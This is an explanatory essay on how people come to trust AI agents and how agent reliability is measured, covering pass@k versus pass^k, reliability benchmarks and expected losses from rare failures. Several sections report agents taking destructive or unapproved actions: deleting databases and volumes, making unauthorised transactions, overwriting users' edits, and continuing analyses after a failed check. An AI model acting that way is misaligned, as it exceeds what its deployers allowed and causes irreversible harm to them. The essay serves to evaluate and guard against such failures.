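The order in which people see an agent's successes and failures can affect their trust, even when they see all of them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) asked people to judge a system's labels for 40 images of insects and similar animals. The system got 19 labels right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first, and they rated their trust after every five images. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year.

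Among the people with training, those who saw the errors first trusted the system much less overall, and their trust stayed low even as the labels improved. One noticed the improvement but said the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors appeared; 21 of the 28 said so afterwards.

The novices trusted the system whichever order they saw, and they overestimated its accuracy. They probably could not recognise most of the errors, so nearly every label may have looked like a success to them. Many deployers are in a similar position because they use an agent for work they can't check themselves. Someone who doesn't write software may see that a program runs but not know what the agent deleted to make it run.

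*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which people checked, with a model's help, whether cooks in videos had followed kitchen rules. People who saw the model's strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what the model could do. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people simply adjust their trust as evidence arrives. Whether it is safer to see strengths or weaknesses first depends on whether too much or too little trust would do more harm, and for a destructive permission it is usually too much.

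### From one job to the next

A general-purpose agent may both sort email and edit a database, so a good impression from one job can affect how much people expect of it in the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each job, and the order of the jobs varied. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

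For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one job, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants couldn't have known that this one was scripted. But the result shows how people can form expectations about an AI's performance on a job before seeing it do that job. Yue's case involved a smaller jump, from one inbox to another.

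The researchers also had participants state, before each job, how much one correct or incorrect answer would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy. They used these statements to calculate how far each person should move under Bayes' rule. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which counts against the idea that a single success transforms people's opinions.

Slow learning doesn't protect people who start out too confident, because they need to see many failures before their estimates come down. Participants who generally trusted automation began with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point scale, and so did participants with greater AI literacy. A deployer who thinks highly of an agent after a demonstration may therefore have held most of that opinion beforehand.

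### Losses that have not happened yet

A rare failure is unlikely to appear in a short trial. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared students who read the exact odds of two options with students who learned about the options by sampling them. The second group could press a button to sample each option as often as they liked, and then made one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among the students who sampled, 72% took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the odds.

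The students typically sampled about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. A loss with a 10% chance does not appear in seven draws 48% of the time (0.9^7), so many of the students had probably never seen the large loss. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that this accounts for most of the difference and that people used the outcomes they saw reasonably. If that is right, urging deployers to reason more carefully will not help much, because they need to see more attempts or a measured failure rate.

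The students who read the odds may also have given the rare loss too much weight, as people often do when a small probability is described to them. A deployer who has read about deleted databases but never used an agent could therefore fear agents more than their failure rate warrants.

People can also treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third was saved from a fault only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission went smoothly, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In a further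 experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a planetary rover.

People could easily make the same mistake with the PocketOS case. They may remember it as ending well because Railway recovered the data, although the agent would have acted no differently if the data had been lost. Whether the next loss will be avoided depends largely on what prevented the last one. If Railway's 48-hour recovery window reverses a deletion, that is some evidence that it will reverse the next one, but a user who happens to see a deletion in time to stop the agent may not be watching the next time.

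### Giving up on a system too soon

There is also good evidence that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. In some, the task was to use application data to predict how well business students would do. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than participants who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

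Some errors damage trust more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. They collected real answers that were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. A person might have made some of these mistakes, but others were strange. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable error, while advice on baby food is a strange one. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable errors and about 450 saw the strange ones. Other parents had rated the two sets as equally useless.

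The strange errors lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable errors did. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable errors. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in choices. The chatbot, Dewey, gave highly useful answers to a large majority of questions, so people who rejected it because of one absurd reply were probably giving up a good source of advice.

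The same reaction may be reasonable when deciding whether to grant destructive access. A parent can ignore a chatbot's absurd answer, so its average quality is what matters, but a deployer has to deal with the consequences of an absurd deletion. Strange failures are particularly worrying because few people will have thought to guard against them. The deployer loses out, however, by also giving up the agent for drafting, searching and other work where mistakes are easy to fix.

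### Which error to expect

Whether people trust an agent too much or too little depends largely on whether they have seen it fail. If an agent fails once in 200 attempts and many deployers each watch it ten times, about 95% of them will see no failures. The other 5% will see at least one, and if they take that at face value, they will overestimate the agent's failure rate by a factor of at least 20. If the agent instead fails once in three attempts, 98% of the deployers will see a failure.

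Over-reliance should therefore be the more common error with agents that seldom fail, and under-reliance with agents that often make small, visible mistakes. The experiments on algorithm aversion are an extreme case of frequent, visible mistakes, because numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right, so anyone who watches a model make several will see errors. As agents improve, more deployers will see only successes, and over-reliance should become more common relative to under-reliance even if nobody becomes more gullible.

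This reasoning assumes that people recognise failures. If they don't, as with the novices in the insect experiment, they can trust a bad agent as much as a good one. The kind of task matters too. An agent that writes an impressive proof and then miscounts the items in a list will probably gain too much trust from the proof and lose too much from the miscount, so whether a deployer trusts it too much or too little may depend on which one they see.

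In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, however, people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less often, even when they rated the AI as equally accurate. An expert programmer may therefore keep an agent away from code she could write herself but give it unrestricted access to a cloud account she barely understands, where she is less able to notice its mistakes.

### From accepting answers to granting permissions

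None of these experiments asked anyone to grant an agent a standing permission. Biswas and colleagues came fairly close by studying delegation, in which the AI's output stands, rather than consultation, in which a person asks for suggestions but makes the decision. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more often. In the fitted model, the odds of delegating were about a fifth higher when a participant's accuracy rating was 10 points higher. This supports the idea that trust leads people to hand over control, but the effect is modest. Part of the link may also have another cause, because the researchers did not assign people's beliefs at random.

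Delegating one question also commits a person to very little. A participant risked a small part of a bonus worth at most £3, found out at once whether the AI was right, and could take back control in the next round. Permission to delete files, by contrast, stays in force until somebody revokes it, and it covers jobs the deployer has not thought of. The experts in the insect experiment corrected their trust after seeing errors, but when an action is irreversible, the first error may cause the loss before anyone can make that correction.

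Higher stakes could make people more careful, in which case the danger would be smaller than the laboratory results suggest. Dreyfuss and Raux point to earlier research in which very large payments barely reduced errors in updating beliefs. That suggests people's beliefs would be just as wrong outside the laboratory, but they might still act on them more cautiously. Yue, for example, was overconfident by her own account but still told the agent to wait.

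The experiments on AI also measured how often people expected a system to be right, not how much harm they expected when it was wrong. A deployer could estimate an agent's failure rate perfectly without realizing that its worst failure would also destroy the backups, and watching the agent succeed would not reveal this.

Finally, everyone in these experiments knew they were making a choice. In a company, the person who watches the demonstration may not be the one who issues the credentials, and there may be a security review in between. The results are least useful for cases like PocketOS, where Crane did not know the token he had stored could delete a volume.

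## Succeeding once and succeeding every time: pass@k and pass^k

A deployer can learn more about how often an agent fails by running it on the same task several times. Researchers summarise the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. pass@k is more useful when someone can keep the best result and discard the rest. When every attempt takes effect, as with an agent that deletes files, the deployer usually needs something closer to pass^k.

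### Two formulas and their estimators

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k = 1, both formulas reduce to p, so papers often call the ordinary success rate pass@1. The gap between them grows quickly as k increases. An agent with a 70% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. The pass@k formula also gives a publisher's chance of having a success to show after k private attempts.

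Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both measures from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the usual estimators are:

pass@k ≈ 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k attempts that can be chosen from the n. C(n - c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Because only two attempts failed, every group of three includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates across its tasks.

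*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., OpenAI, 2021) popularised pass@k and a method for estimating it. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one try at each and 70.2% with 100 tries at each. Counting a problem as solved if any try worked made sense there because automated tests could pick out a working program and nobody had to use the others.

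Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A real customer-service agent can't make several attempts at a refund and keep the best one. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but many newer benchmarks use pass^k.

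### Two agents with the same average

Imagine two agents that both succeed in 70% of attempts across 100 tasks. The uneven agent always succeeds on 70 of the tasks and never on the other 30. The even agent has a 70% chance of success on every task.

| | Average success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even agent | 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| Uneven agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. The average counts successes regardless of which tasks they came from, but pass^8 raises each task's success rate to the eighth power before averaging, so it also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. An agent with an average of 70% can therefore have a pass^8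 from about 6% to 70%.

One run through all 100 tasks wouldn't distinguish the agents either, since each would probably succeed on about 70. A second run would, because the uneven agent would repeat its first result on every task, while the even agent would do so on only about 58 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

The uneven agent is usually easier to deploy. Its owner can find the 30 tasks it fails, give them to someone else, and rely on it for the rest. The even agent has a 30% chance of failing any task, including one it has just demonstrated successfully. But the uneven agent is only easier to deploy if its owner can recognise the tasks it will fail before it starts them. If those tasks look just like the others, it will also fail without warning.

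### ThinkingBox

A large test of office work included a pair of agents similar to this one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, is set in five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, an online bank and a consultancy. The agent chats with a customer or employee played by another language model, and uses tools to change the company's records under a written policy. It might have to refund part of an order, move a booking or give an employee access to an application.

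When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. The agent may take any steps to reach that state, but the attempt fails if a required change is missing, if a value is wrong, or if the agent changed anything it should have left alone. In 30 of the tasks, its last message must also meet a condition, such as keeping a piece of hotel information confidential. The software resets the database before every attempt.

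The results for five of the models, as Li and colleagues report them, were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 (as reported) | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
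| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 | 77 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. Astra resembles the uneven agent. Kimi-K3 is closer to the even one, but not very close, because an agent with a 57% chance of passing each task would almost never get the same result in all 20 attempts.

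Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, so it would be a better choice than Astra for a deployer who could retry safely and recognise a correct result. A deployer who had to accept every result would do better with Astra, and better still with Opus 5. Opus 5 had the most tasks with no failures, though it still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

The failures were also hard to see. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, it had done both and its last tool call hadn't returned an explicit error. A person watching would probably have counted many of these as successes. In 43% of the failures, the database contained an unintended extra change, which matters to anyone thinking of giving an agent write access.

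Some features of the test probably make the agents look worse than they would in careful use. Li and colleagues ran most of the models at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and they counted technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. Other features make the test easier. The simulated user is cooperative, never changes the goal and isn't supposed to make up facts. For 477 of the tasks, the program doesn't check what the agent told the user, so an agent that made the right change could pass even if it described the change wrongly. The scores are better evidence of how the models compare under the same conditions than of how well any of them would do in a real office.

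### How 44 tasks out of 507 became 11.75%

GPT-5.2 passed 44 tasks in all 20 attempts, which is 8.7% of the 507, yet its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The difference comes from the estimator. Instead of counting groups of attempts, Li and colleagues take the observed success rate on each task and raise it to the power k:

pass^k ≈ (c/n)^k

With this formula, a task that failed once in 20 attempts still adds 0.95^20, or 36% of a task, to the total. A task with two failures adds 12%. For GPT-5.2, tasks that failed only a few times added about 16 to the total, raising it from 44 to roughly 60.

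The estimator that counts groups is stricter. When k equals n, the only group contains every attempt, so a task scores 1 if all 20 succeeded and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues chose the simple formula because the strict one gives zero to every task with even one failure, so it can't distinguish between models that do badly on the harder tasks. That is a fair reason for a leaderboard, but the simple formula is biased upwards. It is like drawing attempts from a pool and putting each one back, so the same success can count several times. For a task with a true success rate of 95%, the real chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%, while the simple formula gives 52% on average.

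Anyone comparing pass^k scores from different papers should therefore check which estimator each paper used. The estimator may even vary within the ThinkingBox results. The 47.53% reported for Opus 5 matches 241 out of 507, so it appears to be the strict share, and the simple formula would probably have given a higher figure. Astra's strict share is 45.6%, so Opus 5 still leads on that measure, but by less than the uncertainty in either score.

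Even for a task chosen in advance, 20 passes out of 20 still leave an upper confidence bound of 14% on the failure rate.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether inconsistency fades as models improve. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant work, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

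They score the consistency of results separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p - 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give only 0.36. In the worked example, the uneven agent would score 1 and the even agent 0.16. With five attempts per task, the even agent's expected score would be about 0.33, because small samples make agents look more consistent than they are. A high score is a good sign only if the success rate is also high, since an agent that always fails also scores 1.

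Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model. When they combined this with other measures, such as whether agents cope with reworded instructions, overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

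The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. That may be harmless in web research, but not when one of the actions is irreversible. An agent that deletes a volume and then checks for a backup takes the same two actions as one that checks first, but it may learn too late that there is no backup.

The ThinkingBox results suggest that this picture is already partly out of date. The newest models in the Princeton study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On ThinkingBox, GPT-5.2 got the same result in all 20 attempts on 24% of tasks, GPT-5.4 on 34%, and GPT-6 Astra on 75%. Progress wasn't steady, since the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, released between GPT-5.4 and Astra, was only 29%. Still, Astra is far more consistent than GPT-5.4 despite a lower average success rate. This supports the argument that consistency and accuracy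 are separate properties, but counts against the idea that consistency has hardly improved.

Consistency on one kind of work may not carry over to another. According to the project's results page, Princeton's *Key Findings*, an agent can be reliable at open-ended research and unreliable at structured customer service, or the reverse. A 90% success rate may be good enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but Princeton considers it unacceptable for unattended work such as managing a database if nobody can predict the failures.

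### Steady scores from unsteady agents

Most published scores come from running an agent once on each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores depend on luck. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and two randomness settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests for the fixes. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

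The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one of the programs, for example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who runs each version once and reports a gain of two or three points may have measured only noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at a typical level of noise, detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

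An agent's total score stays within a few points only because luck on different tasks mostly cancels out. That variation may matter little to a deployer choosing between agents that differ by 20 points, but many individual tasks have mixed results. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 34.4% in one program. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so on 37% of the tasks, five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% in the other program and still had mixed results on 27% of tasks. A deployer who watches one attempt at one task has no other results to average out the luck.

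The study also traced how runs that begin identically diverge. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to change a component of Django, a tool for building websites. Its reasoning was the same in both runs for 93 tokens. Then it wrote that it would "search" for the component in the first run and "check" the source code in the second. In the first run, the model went on to look inside a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

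Both runs used a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token. Rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Across the whole experiment, runs at a temperature of zero diverged later, but their scores weren't reliably steadier. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent will repeat a successful demonstration just because the instruction and settings are the same.

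All three models are well behind the current best, and none of the 12 combinations averaged much above 64%. An agent that nearly always succeeds has less room to vary. On the other hand, both agent programs kept the full history of each session, so the results don't include any extra randomness from compaction, the step Yue blamed for her lost mail.

### Easy questions, four times over

An agent with a very high success rate may still not be dependable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the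 Easiest Questions*.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for getting a family right at least once. On family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Independent errors can explain a drop of that size, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right will get all four right 88.5% of the time. The test also provides evidence that pass@k can be almost useless for choosing between models. Across 12 models, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. If each developer had shown only its model's best answer from every family, the weakest model would have looked nearly as good as the strongest.

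The scores don't show how often models fail on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd. They were looking for weak points, and vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam also consists of single questions rather than jobs with tools. The vision errors are a reason for caution about an agent that works from screenshots, but they are weak evidence about one that reads only text.

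### What pass^k leaves out

pass^k depends heavily on the choice of k. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%. The choice can also reverse a ranking. Compare an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task with one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others. The 90% agent has the higher pass^k up to k = 6 and the lower one from k = 7. A sensible k for a deployer is the number of times the agent will do the job before anyone reviews its work, which for a daily task could easily be in the hundreds. Benchmarks seldom go that far because every extra attempt costs money.

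The measure also counts all failures equally. In ThinkingBox, an attempt fails whether the agent enters the wrong ticket status or cancels the wrong customer's policy. Suppose one agent fails in 10% of attempts, always by stopping to ask for help, and another fails in 1%, always by deleting the database. Their pass^8 scores would be 43% and 92%, so a deployer who looked only at pass^8 would pick the agent that deletes the database. Averaging can also hide rare, severe violations, so Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measures out of their overall reliability score.

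Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one fixed task, whereas most real work varies. If the even and uneven agents from the worked example each attempt eight different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, both have a 6% chance of completing all eight. The uneven agent's pass^8 of 70% is a good guide for someone who will use the agent repeatedly for the same few jobs, but for someone whose jobs are always new, the average success rate already contains most of the useful information.

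Repeating a task can't show how an agent behaves when the right action changes, either. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of industrial data-analysis tasks that were identical up to a certain point. In one version, the data passed a quality check and the agent should have continued. In the other, the data failed and the agent should have stopped or changed course. Thirteen models made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they shouldn't have. They often reported the failed check correctly but continued anyway.

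Peng and colleagues count running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent's final report doesn't use it, so the 19% somewhat overstates the practical harm. Experts who reviewed a sample of the reports estimated that the agents had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have held back. An agent like this could still have an excellent pass^k on tasks where continuing is correct. Before granting destructive access, a deployer would want to test the agent repeatedly on tasks where the correct action is to leave everything alone.

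Finally, real systems aren't reset between attempts as benchmarks are. If an agent damages a customer's record on Monday, it starts Tuesday's work with the damaged record. A bad update from the model's supplier could also make every later attempt less likely to succeed. Success over a long period can therefore be less likely than p^k, which assumes that p stays the same and that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt.

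### When pass@k is the right measure

Pass@k is still the right measure when somebody can check each result before using it, as with mathematical proofs. A programmer, for example, can have an agent write eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. For that programmer, the even agent, with its pass@8 of 99.99%, is much more useful than the uneven one, which will never solve 30% of the tasks.

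The benefit depends on the quality of the check. If an agent produces a correct result 10% of the time and the check accepts every correct result but also 5% of wrong ones, only 69% of accepted results will be correct (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05)). More attempts raise the chance that the check accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted result is correct. Superficial checks accept far more wrong results. In the ThinkingBox data, a reviewer who accepted any attempt that changed a record, ended normally and showed no error in the last tool call would have accepted two-thirds of the failures.

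pass@k is also the natural measure for finding out whether a dangerous ability exists. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often try many times and needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would look harmless in a single test, yet it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries. Evaluators who reported only its average, or its pass^k, would badly understate the danger.

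The same arithmetic applies to an agent's own accidents. If an agent makes an unapproved deletion in one session in 1,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 sessions.

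## Rare destructive failures and what they cost

An agent that makes one unapproved deletion in every 1,000 sessions may be well worth using or disastrous, depending on what it deletes, so a success rate alone doesn't describe the risk. The deployer has to combine the frequency of failures with their severity.

### An agent with a 99.95% record

Let q be the failure rate for one kind of destructive failure, N the number of attempts and L the average loss each time the failure happens. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is:

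1 - (1 - q)^N

The expected loss, meaning the average over many deployers in the same position, is:

N × q × L

Suppose an agent saves $20 of staff time on each task, but on average once in 2,000 tasks it erases a database that costs $200,000 to replace. Then q is 0.05%, and the agent completes 99.95% of its tasks without doing damage. Over 10,000 tasks, it saves $200,000 but erases five databases on average, which cost $1 million to replace, so the deployer's expected net loss is $800,000. The chance of at least one erasure, which is enough to cancel the whole saving, is 99.3%. The chance of two or more is 96%, so most deployers would lose money, not just a few unlucky ones.

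Each task saves $20 but carries $100 in expected losses, so the agent would break even only if it erased a database once in 10,000 tasks. Its early record would still look excellent. A deployer has a 95% chance of getting through the first 100 tasks without an erasure and a 61% chance of getting through the first 1,000. After 1,000 tasks without an erasure, the agent would have saved $20,000, which would look like good evidence for giving it more work.

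Most deployers would stop using an agent after it erased a database. Stopping would limit their losses, but they would still lose money on average. The first erasure comes after an average of 2,000 tasks, when the agent has saved about $40,000, and it costs the deployer $200,000.

### Estimating the size of a loss

If the deployer had a tested backup and could restore the database from it for $2,000, the expected loss over 10,000 tasks would fall from $1 million to $10,000, and the same agent would be well worth using.

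L is an average, and a few very large losses can account for most of it. Suppose that 99 deletions in 100 destroy something worth $1,000 and the other destroys something worth $20 million. The average is still about $200,000. But over 10,000 tasks the deployer will probably see about five deletions, and there is a 95% chance that none of them is a $20 million loss. Someone who estimated L from that experience would put it at $1,000 and conclude that the agent had cost $5,000 and saved $200,000. A record of small accidents can therefore mislead much as a record of successes can. It is safer to estimate the worst case from what the agent's credentials can reach than from what it has broken so far.

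Expected loss also gives one loss of $1 million the same weight as a hundred losses of $10,000. That is reasonable for a large company that could absorb either. A small firm might survive the hundred small losses, spread over a few years, but be ruined by the single large one, so the chance of at least one such loss matters more to it than the expected loss.

### Princeton's safety measures

Rabanser and colleagues, in the Princeton study of agent reliability, also measure frequency and severity separately. They begin with a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data and not carrying out destructive operations, and have a language model check each attempt for violations. Compliance is the share of attempts with no violation. For each attempt that does contain one, they take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their harm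 score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder violations. The combined safety score is:

1 - (1 - compliance) × (1 - harm score)

The term subtracted from 1 is the violation rate times the average severity, so it is a version of q × L in which L is severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, because an average would hide the risk of rare, severe failures. If safety were a fourth equal part, a fall from 1 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel it. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for any deterioration in it.

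This seems right, but the safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of attempts scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The scale treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as a mild one, but erasing a database can easily cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error. The agent in the worked example would score 0.9995 for safety while losing its owner an average of $80 per task. A deployer therefore needs to see the two parts separately and replace the severity weights with estimates of the actual losses.

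On the airline tasks from τ-bench, the newest models had far fewer violations than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even infrequent severe violations can rule out a deployment, but their test was too small to measure very rare ones. Each model made 130 attempts (five runs of 26 tasks), so an agent with the 0.05% failure rate of the worked example would have about a 6% chance of showing even one such failure.

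### OpenAI's tests for lost data

Developers have begun to publish figures on destructive actions in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI had also noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made while the model was working. During training, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It then tested whether the model preserves such changes and avoids destructive actions.

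OpenAI compared four models on this test in its GPT-5.5 card. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has results for newer models and includes a stricter score, which requires the agent to finish the task correctly without overwriting anything. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Avoidance, GPT-5.5 card | Avoidance, GPT-5.6 card | Avoidance and correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | | |
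| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The stricter score is useful because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect avoidance score. Sol's drop from 0.83 to 0.44 suggests that it did not complete the job correctly in nearly half of the cases where it protected the user's data.

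OpenAI plants the conflicting changes to provoke the failure, so Sol's score of 0.83 doesn't mean that it destroys data in 17% of ordinary tasks. The slight decline from GPT-5.5 to Sol is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious and trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them.

A model can score well on avoidance and still do badly on a related test. OpenAI had agents work through long sessions and then undo their own changes while keeping the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 for avoidance, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, below the previous model's 0.18. GPT-5.5 reached 0.57. The training against overwriting may have worked well in the situation it covered but done little in a similar one.

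In a broader set of workplace tests covering email, web browsing, project management and sales, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tests and the newer Astra model in 0.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests as deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, although each task had a safe way to finish. When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, the default instructions about when to stop and ask the user, both rates were 0.0%.

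A failure rate of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. Rounding also matters, because any rate below 0.05% appears as 0.0%, and the agent in the worked example loses a great deal of money at a failure rate of almost exactly 0.05%.

The category also excludes some irreversible actions, such as unauthorised transactions. In the same tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time without the confirmation policy and 4.3% with it, while Sol made them 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's results could reassure a deployer who worries about deleted files, but they should not reassure one who plans to let it spend money.

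### 54,218 simulated coding tasks

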